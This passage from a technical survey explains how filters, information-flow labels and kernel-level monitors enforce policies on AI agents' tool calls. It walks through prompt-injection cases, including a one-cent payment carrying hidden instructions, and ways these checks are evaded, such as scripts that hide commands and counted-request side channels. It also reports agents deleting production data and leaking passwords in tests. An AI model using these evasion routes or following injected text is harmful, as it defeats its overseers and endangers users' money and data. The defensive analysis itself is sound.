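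Ray uses the same rule to show that a filter at an agent's action boundary can enforce fewer policies. The filter must decide about the payment before the confirmation exists. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it, so the filter isn't transparent. Ray proves that letting the filter replace the payment with another action doesn't help, because a filter that can substitute actions can't enforce any policy that it couldn't already enforce by blocking. A good substitute may still be less disruptive than a refusal.

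A queue would also have trouble with many of an agent's tools, because the agent often needs the result of one call before it can propose the next. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, quote Ligatti and colleagues' point that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have been sent. Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by what a monitor can do with them. It can insert or suppress the opening of a file, insert a delay but not remove one, and suppress an email but not write one on the program's behalf. It can only observe some other events.

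Companies can often avoid the problem by changing the rule or the tool. If the rule requires confirmation before the payment, it becomes a safety property, which an automaton with a few states can enforce. Railway instead changed its tool to delay deletions by 48 hours, so a later event can still cancel them.

Filters that change actions are harder to combine than filters that only block them. Bauer and colleagues warn that one edit automaton may insert an action that another automaton's policy forbids. The result then depends on which automaton runs first, and it may not satisfy both policies.

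### Code inside a tool call

Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a monitor can fail. It may be unable to observe the events that matter, as when nothing in a call shows who asked for it, or it may observe everything relevant but be unable to compute whether the policy is violated. The second problem arises when a tool such as run_python(source) accepts an entire program as its argument. The filter has the program's full text, which determines what the program will do with any given input, but no general method can work out that behavior from the text.

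The reason is a famous result in the theory of computation. Consider a script with two lines:

```
run program X
delete the database
```

Suppose the first line of a script runs a program X, which never touches the database, and the second line deletes the database. The script deletes the database if X finishes, and doesn't if X runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether a script deletes the database could therefore always determine whether X finishes. Determining whether a program finishes is known as the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every X.

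Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to behaviour in general. If a question is about what a program computes, and the answer is not the same for all programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Questions about a program's text are easier. A filter can always check whether a script contains the word "delete", but a script can evade that check by assembling the word from single letters while it runs.

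Rice's theorem is about all programs at once, so a particular script can still be easy to judge. One that only prints the date, for example, is clearly harmless. The usual reply to the theorem is therefore that a filter can refuse whatever it cannot analyse. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must eventually finish. No checker can decide this for every program, but a checker can simulate a program for 100 steps and accept it only if it finishes within them for every possible input. This checker never accepts a program that runs for ever, but it also rejects programs that would finish after more than 100 steps.

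So the reply is sound, but it leads to more false blocks. How much that matters depends on the agent's job. Alice's banking assistant doesn't need to run scripts, so a filter could refuse them all. A programming agent that runs a project's tests executes a lot of code that other people wrote, and it would be nearly useless if a filter allowed only simple scripts.

The alternative is to allow the tool call that starts the script, then check each file deletion or network connection as the script attempts it. Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitors enforce undecidable policies this way, by waiting until a forbidden event is about to happen.

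Waiting works only if the monitor can still stop the event when it comes. In another of their examples, a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service can't safely lend the resource to someone else without first determining whether the program will ever use it again, which is another case of the halting problem.

### Ray's theorem for agents

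The results so far are about programs in general. Ray adapts them to filters that check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. The filter in Ray's model can store values such as a user's name, keep counters, and compare both with the data in a call. It can also consult a fixed list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the call and earlier actions, such as "this text contains personal data". The theorem assumes that the answers to these predicates are always correct. Ray deals separately with judges that make mistakes.

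A finite trace is a good prefix if it hasn't yet broken the policy beyond repair. Ray's theorem then says that, relative to the fixed predicates, a deterministic filter can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly if:

- the policy is nonempty, so at least one trace complies with it
- the policy is a safety property
- an automaton with the filter's kind of memory can recognise the good prefixes.

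The proof that these conditions are enough also shows how to build the filter. The filter runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks every call after which the trace would no longer be a good prefix. A blocked call has no effect, so the automaton stays in its current state. The filter never blocks a call from an agent that complies with the policy.

To prove that the policy must be a safety property, suppose it isn't one. Then some infinite trace breaks the policy even though every finite prefix of it can be extended to a compliant trace. If the agent proposes the actions of this trace in order, the filter has the same information at each step as it would in some compliant run, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The filter therefore allows every action, and the agent breaks the policy. Ray shows that this argument also applies to filters that make random choices.

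Schneider's result only ruled policies out, and the deadline example shows that a filter cannot enforce some of the safety properties that were left. Ray's theorem also guarantees that a filter can enforce every policy the theorem does not rule out. This guarantee is possible because every action in the model is a call that the filter can still block, and time is only a label that a trusted clock attaches to a call. The model also treats a blocked call as if nothing had happened. A real agent may respond by trying something else, and Ray analyses that case separately.

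### Three example policies

Ray applies the theorem to an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. The assistant has to follow three policies, and the table shows what a filter needs to enforce each one.

| Policy | Memory | Block the call if | Taken as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | one yes-or-no flag | the flag is set | the filter learns of the revocation |
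| Keep transfers to each recipient under a daily cap | a running total for each recipient and day | the total plus the new amount exceeds the cap | a trusted clock supplies the date |
| Never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list | none | the recipient isn't on the list and the text contains personal data | a correct answer to whether the text contains personal data |

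The revocation policy has the same structure as the rule about file F. The flag starts at "no" and changes to "yes" when the user revokes access. From then on, the filter blocks every attempt to send something.

The cap needs counters. Suppose it is $500, and on Monday Alice's assistant proposes four transfers to Bob:

| Proposed transfer | Total if allowed | Verdict | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
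| $200 | $200 | allow | $200 |
| $250 | $450 | allow | $450 |
| $100 | $550 | block | $450 |
| $50 | $500 | allow | $500 |

The blocked transfer doesn't count towards the total, because no money moved. Transfers to Carol on the same day have their own counter, and so do transfers to Bob on Tuesday, so the filter never has to reset a counter. The counters have to outlast the agent's session, or a new session would start them again from zero.

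These two policies use only facts that software can record: a revocation, a recipient, an amount and a date. The policy on personal data needs no memory, and a filter can look up whether an address is on the approved list, but it is difficult to determine whether an email "contains personal data". An email that says "the woman in the corner office has stopped drinking" contains no name, number or address, but her colleagues would recognise her. Ray therefore classes "contains personal data" as a predicate that only a fallible judge can evaluate.

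Ray's theorem still applies to the policy because it takes the predicate as given. Suppose a company defines personal data as any string of digits in the format of a social security number. A filter can then enforce the policy with no misses and no false blocks, but the email about the colleague still goes out. The guarantee covers only the predicate the company supplied, which may not match what the company meant by personal data.

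### Checking the rules before use

A company will want to check a set of rules for mistakes before relying on it. AWS's analysis tool can find permissions that no request could satisfy. Ray studies a similar question for rules with memory: whether a rule set can ever block anything, which is a minimal requirement for a filter.

In general, no program can tell whether a rule set ever blocks anything. The question is undecidable even with only two counters, if the rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are at zero. One counter might hold the number of open orders and the other the number of unused approvals. Two such counters are enough to carry out any computation that a computer can, and Ray uses this to turn an arbitrary program into a rule set. Each time the agent acts, the rules carry out one step of the program, and they block something only if the program finishes. A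 tool that could always answer the question would therefore solve the halting problem.

A filter can still enforce these rules because it only has to compute the next step at each call, but nobody can build a tool that checks all such rules in advance.

Ray also describes a restricted set of rules for which the check is possible. Counters may only go up, and the rules may compare them with fixed numbers but not with each other. A rule about one recipient can't depend on the totals of other recipients. These restrictions make the number of cases finite. With a cap of $500 and amounts in whole dollars, every total above 500 has the same consequences, so a checker needs to consider only the values from 0 to 501. If the agent can exceed the cap for any recipient, it can do so without sending money to anyone else, so the checker needs to consider only one recipient.

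The check may still take a long time. Ray proves that the problem is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set, but the time may grow exponentially. Enforcement stays fast because the number of steps needed to look up the right counter is proportional to the logarithm of the number of stored recipients. With a million recipients, a lookup takes about 20 comparisons.

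The restricted rules include the daily cap, the revocation policy, rate limits, and the requirement to log in before access. They don't include a cap that subtracts money a recipient returns, since its counter would have to decrease. A decreasing counter doesn't by itself make a rule set undecidable, but Ray's method doesn't cover rule sets that have one. The results help explain why AWS left stored state out of Cedar. They also suggest that some rules with memory would have been safe to include, at least for this question.

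Basin and colleagues examine a different check, which is whether a monitor can enforce a given policy at all. The answer depends on how someone writes the policy down:

| Form of the policy | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|
| Automaton with a fixed number of states | PSPACE-complete, so as hard as any problem in PSPACE |
| Temporal logic with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still |
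| Automaton with an unlimited stack | undecidable |

Some useful policies require a stack, which is a list that grows and shrinks at one end. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a system that fails must undo all its steps in reverse order before it continues. This policy is enforceable if the monitor can prevent the failure action, but not if it can only observe it. No program can correctly decide, for every policy that requires a stack, whether the policy is enforceable.

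### What the predicates leave open

Even a rule set that passes all these checks can fail to do what its authors wanted. Schneider raises this problem for the rule about reading a file and sending messages. The automaton captures the rule only if its predicate for sending covers every way of sending a message. Some ways are obvious, but others are hidden deep in the system, like the "ping" command in the attack on Claude Code. An automaton that counted only emails and uploads as sending would have followed its rules and still let the secret keys out.

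Schneider advises testing the formal rule against the informal one. Engineers can derive consequences from the formal rule, try it on particular scenarios, or build a prototype and watch what it does. Security automata make this easier, because software for analysing them already exists. But someone still has to notice when a result is wrong, which requires knowing what the rule was supposed to achieve.

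The same applies to PocketOS. "Delete no production volume without approval" is a safety property, and a filter could enforce it with one flag for each volume. A company can work this out from the theory before it writes any code, but the theory can't be used to determine which volumes belong to production.

Even "take no harmful action" is a safety property if the recorded history contains everything that makes an action harmful. A filter with a perfect predicate for harm would need no memory, and the policy would be enforceable under Ray's theorem. The theorem covers which patterns of events a filter can enforce once it has its predicates. It doesn't cover whether "production", "personal data" or "harmful" is true of a particular call, which whoever supplies the predicates has to work out.

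## How much more can a filter see with memory, data tracking and system-level checks?

A filter can compute its predicates only from recorded information, so better records allow better predicates. A filter can store the results of earlier tool calls, track which data influenced a proposed action, or monitor the operating system beneath the tools. Each approach catches harmful actions that checking a single call would miss, but each has its own drawbacks and harmful actions it can't detect.

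### Remembering what earlier calls returned

When Alice asks for the refund, nobody can write the right account number into a rule in advance, because the agent finds it only by reading the transaction history. Sapien, the Google system that Tiffany and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets rules refer to what the agent has read.

A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls as a regular expression, a notation programmers usually use for patterns in text. In `read_inbox . send_email`, the dot means the agent must read the inbox before it sends an email. A plus sign between two calls lets the agent choose either one, a star permits any number of repetitions, and `||` lets the steps of two subtasks interleave freely. `@` stores a completed call under a name, with its arguments and result, so that short Python functions can compare a proposed argument with the stored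 values.

Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy in words. Written out in Sapien's notation, it could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(paid_alice),
           amount    = PREDICATE(was_received))

def paid_alice(recipient):
    return any(t.sender == recipient and t.age_days <= 7
               for t in history.result)

def was_received(amount):
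    return any(t.amount == amount and t.age_days <= 7
               for t in history.result)
```

The agent must list the transactions first. It may then make one payment, to someone who paid Alice in the past seven days and for an amount she received in that time. Suppose Bob sent her $40 last week and nobody else paid her. The table compares this policy with a list of permitted tools and with the same list plus a fixed limit on the amount:

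| Proposed call | Tool allowlist | Allowlist with a $500 limit | Sapien policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| send an email | block | block | block |
| pay $5,000 to an unknown account | allow | block | block |
| pay $40 to an unknown account | allow | allow | block |
| pay $400 to Bob | allow | allow | block |
| pay $40 to Bob before reading the history | allow | allow | block |
| pay $40 to Bob after reading the history | allow | allow | allow |
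| pay Bob another $40 | allow | allow | block |

The allowlist has to include send_money, so it permits any payment. The fixed limit caps the size of each theft, but it can't specify Bob, because whoever sets it hasn't read the history.

The Sapien policy is weaker when several people have paid Alice. Suppose Carol sent her $900 in the same week, and an attacker sent her one cent with instructions hidden in the subject line. The attacker is one of last week's senders, and $900 is one of last week's amounts. The two functions test their arguments separately, so a hijacked agent could send the attacker $900. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that Sapien permits every action that fits an ambiguous request. If Alice asks for a reply to Bob and her inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the policy allows a reply to either.

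Sapien enforces a policy by turning it into an automaton much like Schneider's, but with stored values. A call passes if it and the calls before it could begin a permitted sequence. Sometimes the engine has to keep several interpretations of the same history. In one example from the paper, an agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order, and both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either subtask, because the policy leaves the search terms open, so the engine keeps both possibilities. When the agent later proposes to forward a particular message, the engine tests whether that message is an Acme invoice from the search assigned to the invoice subtask. Only one assignment passes, and the engine discards the other.

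With some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list," the agent learns what the task is only after it starts. In this example, the policy at first permits only fetching the list. Once the list arrives, the engine fills a placeholder in the policy with new rules. This is much stricter than permitting every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the list can also change what the policy allows.

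### How many attacks Sapien rules out

Tiffany and colleagues tested their policies under the worst-case assumptions that an attacker controls the agent completely and can fool any model that reads untrusted text, including the optional model checks inside a Sapien policy. They trusted only the model that writes the policies, and only while it reads nothing from the attacker. To determine whether each policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal, they replayed known attacks, had an adversarial agent look for openings, and judged the remaining cases by hand.

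| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by tool allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

AgentDojo's attackers usually need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so even an allowlist stops most of them. Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and programming tasks, comes without attacks, so the researchers wrote attack goals that use the same tools as the user's task. In one case, the user wants a file that summarises interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to present a rejected candidate as a strong hire. The allowlist has to permit the tool that writes the file. Storing earlier results roughly doubles the share of attacks ruled out on the full benchmark. But the researchers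 barred every agent from using a tool that runs arbitrary Python code, so the figures don't cover one of the hardest kinds of call to judge.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the policies in place. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the 20-task part of Toolathlon, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures came from rules that were too literal. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury".

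Of the attacks that remained possible, 82 per cent on AgentDojo and 84 per cent on Toolathlon were what the researchers call semantic. In these attacks, the agent uses the right tool on the right file or recipient, and the harm is usually in the text it writes, as in the interview summary. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that generally no policy permits only appropriate sequences of actions, even in a language as expressive as theirs. For example, code can't test exactly whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

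Other harm involves no tool call. One AgentDojo attacker only wants the agent to output a certain sentence in its final answer, and this goal accounts for 36 per cent of the successful attacks on that benchmark. An injected instruction can also cause the agent to stop working, which leaves Sapien no call to block.

### Tracking where data came from

Sapien's variables record what a tool returned, but not who wrote it. The one-cent payment and Bob's payment are both entries in the bank's history, even though the attacker wrote the text in one of them. In Ray's experiment, each instruction came with a trustworthy label for its source, but a running system has to track sources itself.

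Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along as programs copy and combine the data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which applies the method to agents, uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records which sources influenced it. A rule can then block an email containing text the recipient may not see, or a payment to an account number that came from an untrusted web page.

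Labels have to stay attached to data through every processing step. If a program combines a public document with a secret one, the result is labeled secret. If it copies an account number out of a stranger's email, the number stays labeled untrusted wherever it goes.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, was an early system that used such labels for agents. It divides the work between two models, as Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain. Suppose Alice asks it to pay the plumber's invoice:

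1. A privileged model reads Alice's request and writes a plan, which finds the email, extracts the account number and the amount, and calls send_money. It never reads the email.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the two values in a fixed format. It can't call any tools.
3. The system labels both values with their origin.
4. Before send_money runs, a policy checks the labels and decides whether the payment may go ahead.

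An instruction hidden in the email can't add a second payment, because the plan is complete before any model reads the email. It can still affect the values. A forged invoice produces the same plan as a real one, but with the wrong account number. Because the label shows that the number came from an email and not from Alice, a policy could require that the email came from an address Alice has used before, or hold the payment until she confirms it. This handles the plumber's invoice better than a rule that ignores all outside content, although an attacker who has taken over the plumber's email account would still pass the address check.

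The quarantined model must not be able to remove labels from the data it handles. *SPA* (2026) describes a related system that keeps its labels from one request to the next and gives anything the quarantined model writes the combined labels of everything it read. An attacker therefore can't turn an untrusted account number into a trusted one by having the model rewrite it.

This design gives up some flexibility. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a CaMeL plan must carry out the task itself, while a Sapien policy lets the agent choose among many permitted routes.

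### A graph of what influenced each action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks data without changing how the agent plans. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes an earlier version of FORGE called PCAS. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE traces the arrows backwards from it and applies the policy to everything it reaches.

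The policies are in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. The following rules, adapted from the paper's main example, stop an agent from emailing secrets to outsiders under the influence of untrusted text:

```
Untrusted(x) :- WrittenByOutsider(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Secret(x)    :- SensitiveFile(x).
Secret(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalEmail(x), Untrusted(x), Secret(x).
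```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second rule makes an event untrusted if it depends on another untrusted event. Because the rule refers to itself, the label passes along a chain of dependencies of any length.

In the example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from a vendor and email the summary back. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, then an internal file, and then tries to send the email. The email depends on both texts, so it is labelled both untrusted and secret, and FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would be labelled untrusted but not secret, and FORGE would allow the same call to send_email.

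The graph is also useful when several agents work at once, because the order of log entries may not show which event influenced which. A policy can require that an action depends on an approval from the same agent's session. Palumbo and colleagues tested such a rule on a team of agents that look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. Their answers were correct in every run.

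FORGE guarantees compliance if it intercepts every action that the policy covers and the graph contains every influence that matters. A missing arrow in the graph can let a forbidden action through, while an unnecessary one only causes extra blocks.

### When labels spread to everything

FORGE has to record many unnecessary dependencies, because it treats each message from a model as dependent on every message in the history the model received. If an ordinary program adds two numbers and doesn't use a third, an analyst can show that the third had no effect on the result. A language model processes its whole input together, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, the model's output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. After enough steps, every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which the paper calls label explosion.

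For example, suppose an agent makes ten tool calls with one continuous history, and the third call reads a confidential file. That call and the seven after it all count as confidential, even if the agent only looks up train times in the last five. If a second agent with its own history handled those five calls, only three of the ten would count as confidential.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far such a division of labour can help. They simulated teams of agents without a language model and counted the share of tool calls that introduced or carried a sensitive label. Labels spread further when agents had to pass messages through intermediaries, because each intermediary picked up the label. In teams of five where 4 out of 20 calls introduced a sensitive label, routing all messages through a central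 agent instead of connecting agents directly raised that share by about 5 percentage points.

Labels spread less in larger teams and in teams that kept the sensitive tools with a few agents. But larger teams have more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other agent, a team of 5 has 10 connections and a team of 20 has 190. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels.

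The effect on real tasks can be severe. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies in FORGE by running AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The first policy, from an earlier information flow system called FIDES, forbids all consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The second, their own provenance policy, judges each action separately by whether the user requested its effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all four configurations in the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

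| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| tool allowlist for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The FIDES policy stops nearly all attacks, but the agent fails two thirds of its ordinary tasks, because most AgentDojo tasks involve reading something an outsider could have written. The provenance policy is almost as secure and lets the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. When there is no attack, its completion rate is still about 11 percentage points lower than with the simple allowlist, a trade-off that may suit a bank better than a travel planner. The attack rates aren't comparable with Sapien's, because Palumbo and colleagues counted attacks that worked on a real model, while the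 Sapien test assumed the model always obeys the attacker.

Another way to limit the spread is to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two systems that do this, CaMeL and FIDES. The drawback is that the planning model can't adjust its plan in response to that text.

A system can also remove labels deliberately. Declassification releases certain secret data, and endorsement lets a program treat certain untrusted data as trusted for a specific purpose. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that researchers classify declassification rules by what they release, who may release it, and where and when. A clinic's billing agent might release the total of a bill but not the diagnosis. This is easy if the total has its own database field, but if a model has written the patient a letter, something has to judge whether the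 letter reveals the diagnosis. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a second model makes this kind of judgement. It receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". The software still applies labels deterministically, but it relies on a fallible model to decide when to override them.

### What a permitted flow can carry

Even accurate labels describe only where data came from and who may have it, not whether it is true or what the recipient will do with it. *Agent libOS* states that its flow checks can't control what a recipient does after delivery. Suppose Alice's assistant emails her accountant an income figure with a digit missing. The email passes because every source is trusted and the accountant is cleared to receive her financial records. The bribe to the building official would also pass, since the director requested the payment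 and the money belongs to the company.

Tiffany and colleagues criticise information flow systems for assuming that an agent behaves correctly unless untrusted data influences it, and therefore allowing any action without that influence. No attacker was involved in the deletion at PocketOS. If the company had labelled its own files as trusted, a policy against untrusted influence would have allowed the deletion.

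Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer to the user. A PDF might contain an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent can't act on the instruction, but it may repeat it in a summary, and a person who trusts the summary may forward the file.

Information can also leak without passing through any labelled value. In another example from Tallam and Miller, a program fetches a harmless web page N times, where N is a secret number. Each request contains only public data, but whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the requests. A rule that checks the content of each request can't prevent this, because the secret is in the number of requests. Blocking every loop that depends on a secret would stop the leak, but it would also block legitimate tasks that need such a loop.

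### The semantic gap in virtual machines

A filter can also run beneath the operating system, and the term "semantic gap" comes from an early attempt at this. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and the program that runs it is a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor. Around 2000, security researchers began to put their monitoring tools in the hypervisor, because an intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off any monitor inside it. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on a recent system of this kind, credits Garfinkel and Rosenblum with proposing in 2003 to detect attacks by reading a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

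The hypervisor can access everything in the virtual machine, but only as bytes in memory, blocks on a disk and packets on a network. Security rules, however, are about files, users and programs. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes this mismatch as the classic semantic gap problem. For example, to check whether someone has changed the password file, the monitor first has to work out which disk blocks contain it.

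Researchers made progress on this problem because operating systems store files according to known, fixed conventions. A monitor that implements the same conventions can recover the files from the disk blocks. This becomes unreliable if the intruder changes the operating system itself.

A filter inside the operating system doesn't have to reconstruct files and processes, because the operating system manages them. But it has no comparable way to recover an action's purpose. Alice's reason for a payment may be in a conversation with her assistant, in last month's email or only in her head, and no convention determines how to read it from the computer's memory. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what checks at this level miss. A tool's response that contains an injected instruction is well-formed data and breaks no operating system rule. When an agent writes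 a file with content that an attacker planted in the agent's memory weeks earlier, the operating system registers an ordinary write by a program that has permission.

### Checking rules inside the operating system

The operating system is still a useful place for a filter, because every program depends on it to start other programs, open files and connect to the network. A filter on tool calls may see only that the agent runs a script called release.sh, while a filter in the operating system can also see each program the script starts.

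ActPlane, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, presented in June 2026, enforces rules from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a programming agent must run the tests before it commits code, which means recording the changes in the project's history. For a project in Python, it could look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "codex"

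rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run the tests again, then commit."
```

The first line attaches the label AGENT to the agent's process. If a git process with that label tries to commit, the rule ends it unless the test program has finished without an error since the last change to a Python file. An agent that edits a Python file after passing the tests therefore has to run them again before it can commit. The last line is the message the agent receives when the rule blocks a commit.

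ActPlane also uses information flow control, but it labels processes, files and network connections instead of sentences in a model's context. A process passes its labels to every process it starts and every file it writes, and a process that reads a labelled file acquires the file's labels. If the agent hides the commit in a script, git still inherits the label AGENT, and the rule applies. A rule can also stop any process that has read a file of passwords from connecting to the internet, whatever the process is called.

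Zheng and colleagues tested this with 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, they prepared two runs that followed it and three that broke it directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. A run counted as correct if a compliant agent could carry on, or if an agent that had broken the rule was caught and then complied. A language model graded the 190 runs.

| Filter | Correct outcomes overall | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant runs wrongly stopped (of 76) |
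|---|---|---|---|
| model that judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, labels at the tool level | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

The filters did about equally well on direct violations. On violations hidden in another file, the three tool-level filters caught almost nothing, because the forbidden command never appeared in a tool call. ActPlane detected 77 per cent of all violations and the others between 34 and 40 per cent. These detection rates are a better measure of what ActPlane's position adds than the overall score, which also depends on the messages that tell the agent how to comply. Without these messages, ActPlane still detected 75 per cent of violations, but its overall score fell to 53.7 per cent.

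The extra checks slow the computer down slightly. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's work took 1.9 per cent longer, and building the Linux kernel, which starts many processes, took 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues say ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, cover side channels like the counted web requests, or recognise different programs that do the same job. An agent that wrote its own replacement for git could commit without starting a process called "git", although ActPlane could still observe the files and connections the replacement used. Labels can also build up over a long session until they restrict too much, as they do in a model's context. The researchers suggest starting a fresh process to clear inherited labels.

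Some actions are harder to judge from the operating system than from the tool call. When Alice's assistant calls send_money, a filter at the tool level can read the recipient and the amount, while a filter in the operating system sees an encrypted connection to the bank. The deletion at PocketOS took place on Railway's servers. The kernel can see the text of a shell command, but a short program could have sent the same request without revealing it in the program's name or arguments.

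A second test shows how often ActPlane misses harmful actions for such reasons. Zheng and colleagues ran an agent on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that invite unsafe actions, such as leaking passwords or falsifying financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. Using rules a model wrote from each task's description, ActPlane stopped 78 of these actions before they did any harm, but it also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it.

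The remaining 28 cases fall into three groups. In some, the harm was in a chat message and left no trace in the operating system. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service, where ActPlane could not observe it. More extensive monitoring could detect those changes. In the rest, the agent wrote unsafe content into a file. ActPlane could have blocked the write, but only with a rule that also blocked harmless content in the same place.

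## What share of written safety rules can become deterministic checks?

Even a filter that monitors every process and message needs rules to apply. Companies and programmers often write rules for their agents in ordinary English, and researchers have begun to count how many of those rules a program could enforce. Two counts from 2026 seem to disagree. In one, code could enforce 74 per cent of the rules, while the figures in the other imply about 22 per cent.

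### Benchmarks without rules

The higher figure comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They collected 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of tool-calling agents and looked in each one for the rules the agent had to follow.

| Rules given to the agent | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
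| only goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| verifiable rules for the agent as a whole | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
| unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |
| total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

Benchmarks in the first row penalize agents for breaking norms they weren't given. In AgentHarm, for example, agents should refuse to forge a passport, but their instructions don't state that safety takes priority over the user's request. A typical goal in the second row is "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", with no definition of "unsafe". A rule is verifiable if someone can tell from the agent's actions whether the agent followed it. One airline benchmark, for instance, prohibits the agent from helping with a booking if the customer has already flown part of it.

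Unstated norms are hard to reconstruct from examples. For domain-specific benchmarks that lacked rules, Hong and colleagues wanted to derive them from the graded examples, but the examples often conflicted. In one task from a benchmark about customer records, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge from recent discussions whether a sales lead is qualified. In another, it is supposed to answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both tasks.

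A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them. An airline assistant, for example, can look up, change and cancel bookings. A general-purpose agent can take on almost any task with broad tools such as a command line or a web browser. Hong and colleagues put Claude Code in this group. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents included verifiable rules that apply across tasks, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the number of things such an agent can do. Someone can write down what each of an airline assistant's tools must not do, but can't list everything a command line can do. Breadth can't be the whole explanation, though, because 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks had no such rules either.

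### Rules for three narrow agents

Hong and colleagues then examined the policies of three domain-specific agents: an airline assistant from τ²-Bench, an in-car voice assistant from CAR-bench, and a medical records assistant from MedAgentBench. The first two benchmarks came with written policies. MedAgentBench had none, so the researchers had language models write one, partly from a description of the assistant and its tools and partly from an automated analysis of possible hazards.

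For each requirement, they decided whether any of six kinds of check could enforce it:

| Check | What it does | Example for an airline |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | compares a call's arguments with the records | cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
| schema constraint | rejects output in the wrong form | accept only a valid tool call or a message to the user |
| temporal logic | requires events to happen in a certain order | block all other tools until the login succeeds |
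| information flow | restricts where data may go | keep other passengers' data away from the agent |
| user confirmation | has the software itself ask the user | ask the customer before every cancellation |
| response template | replaces the model's words with fixed text | show a standard summary after a cancellation |

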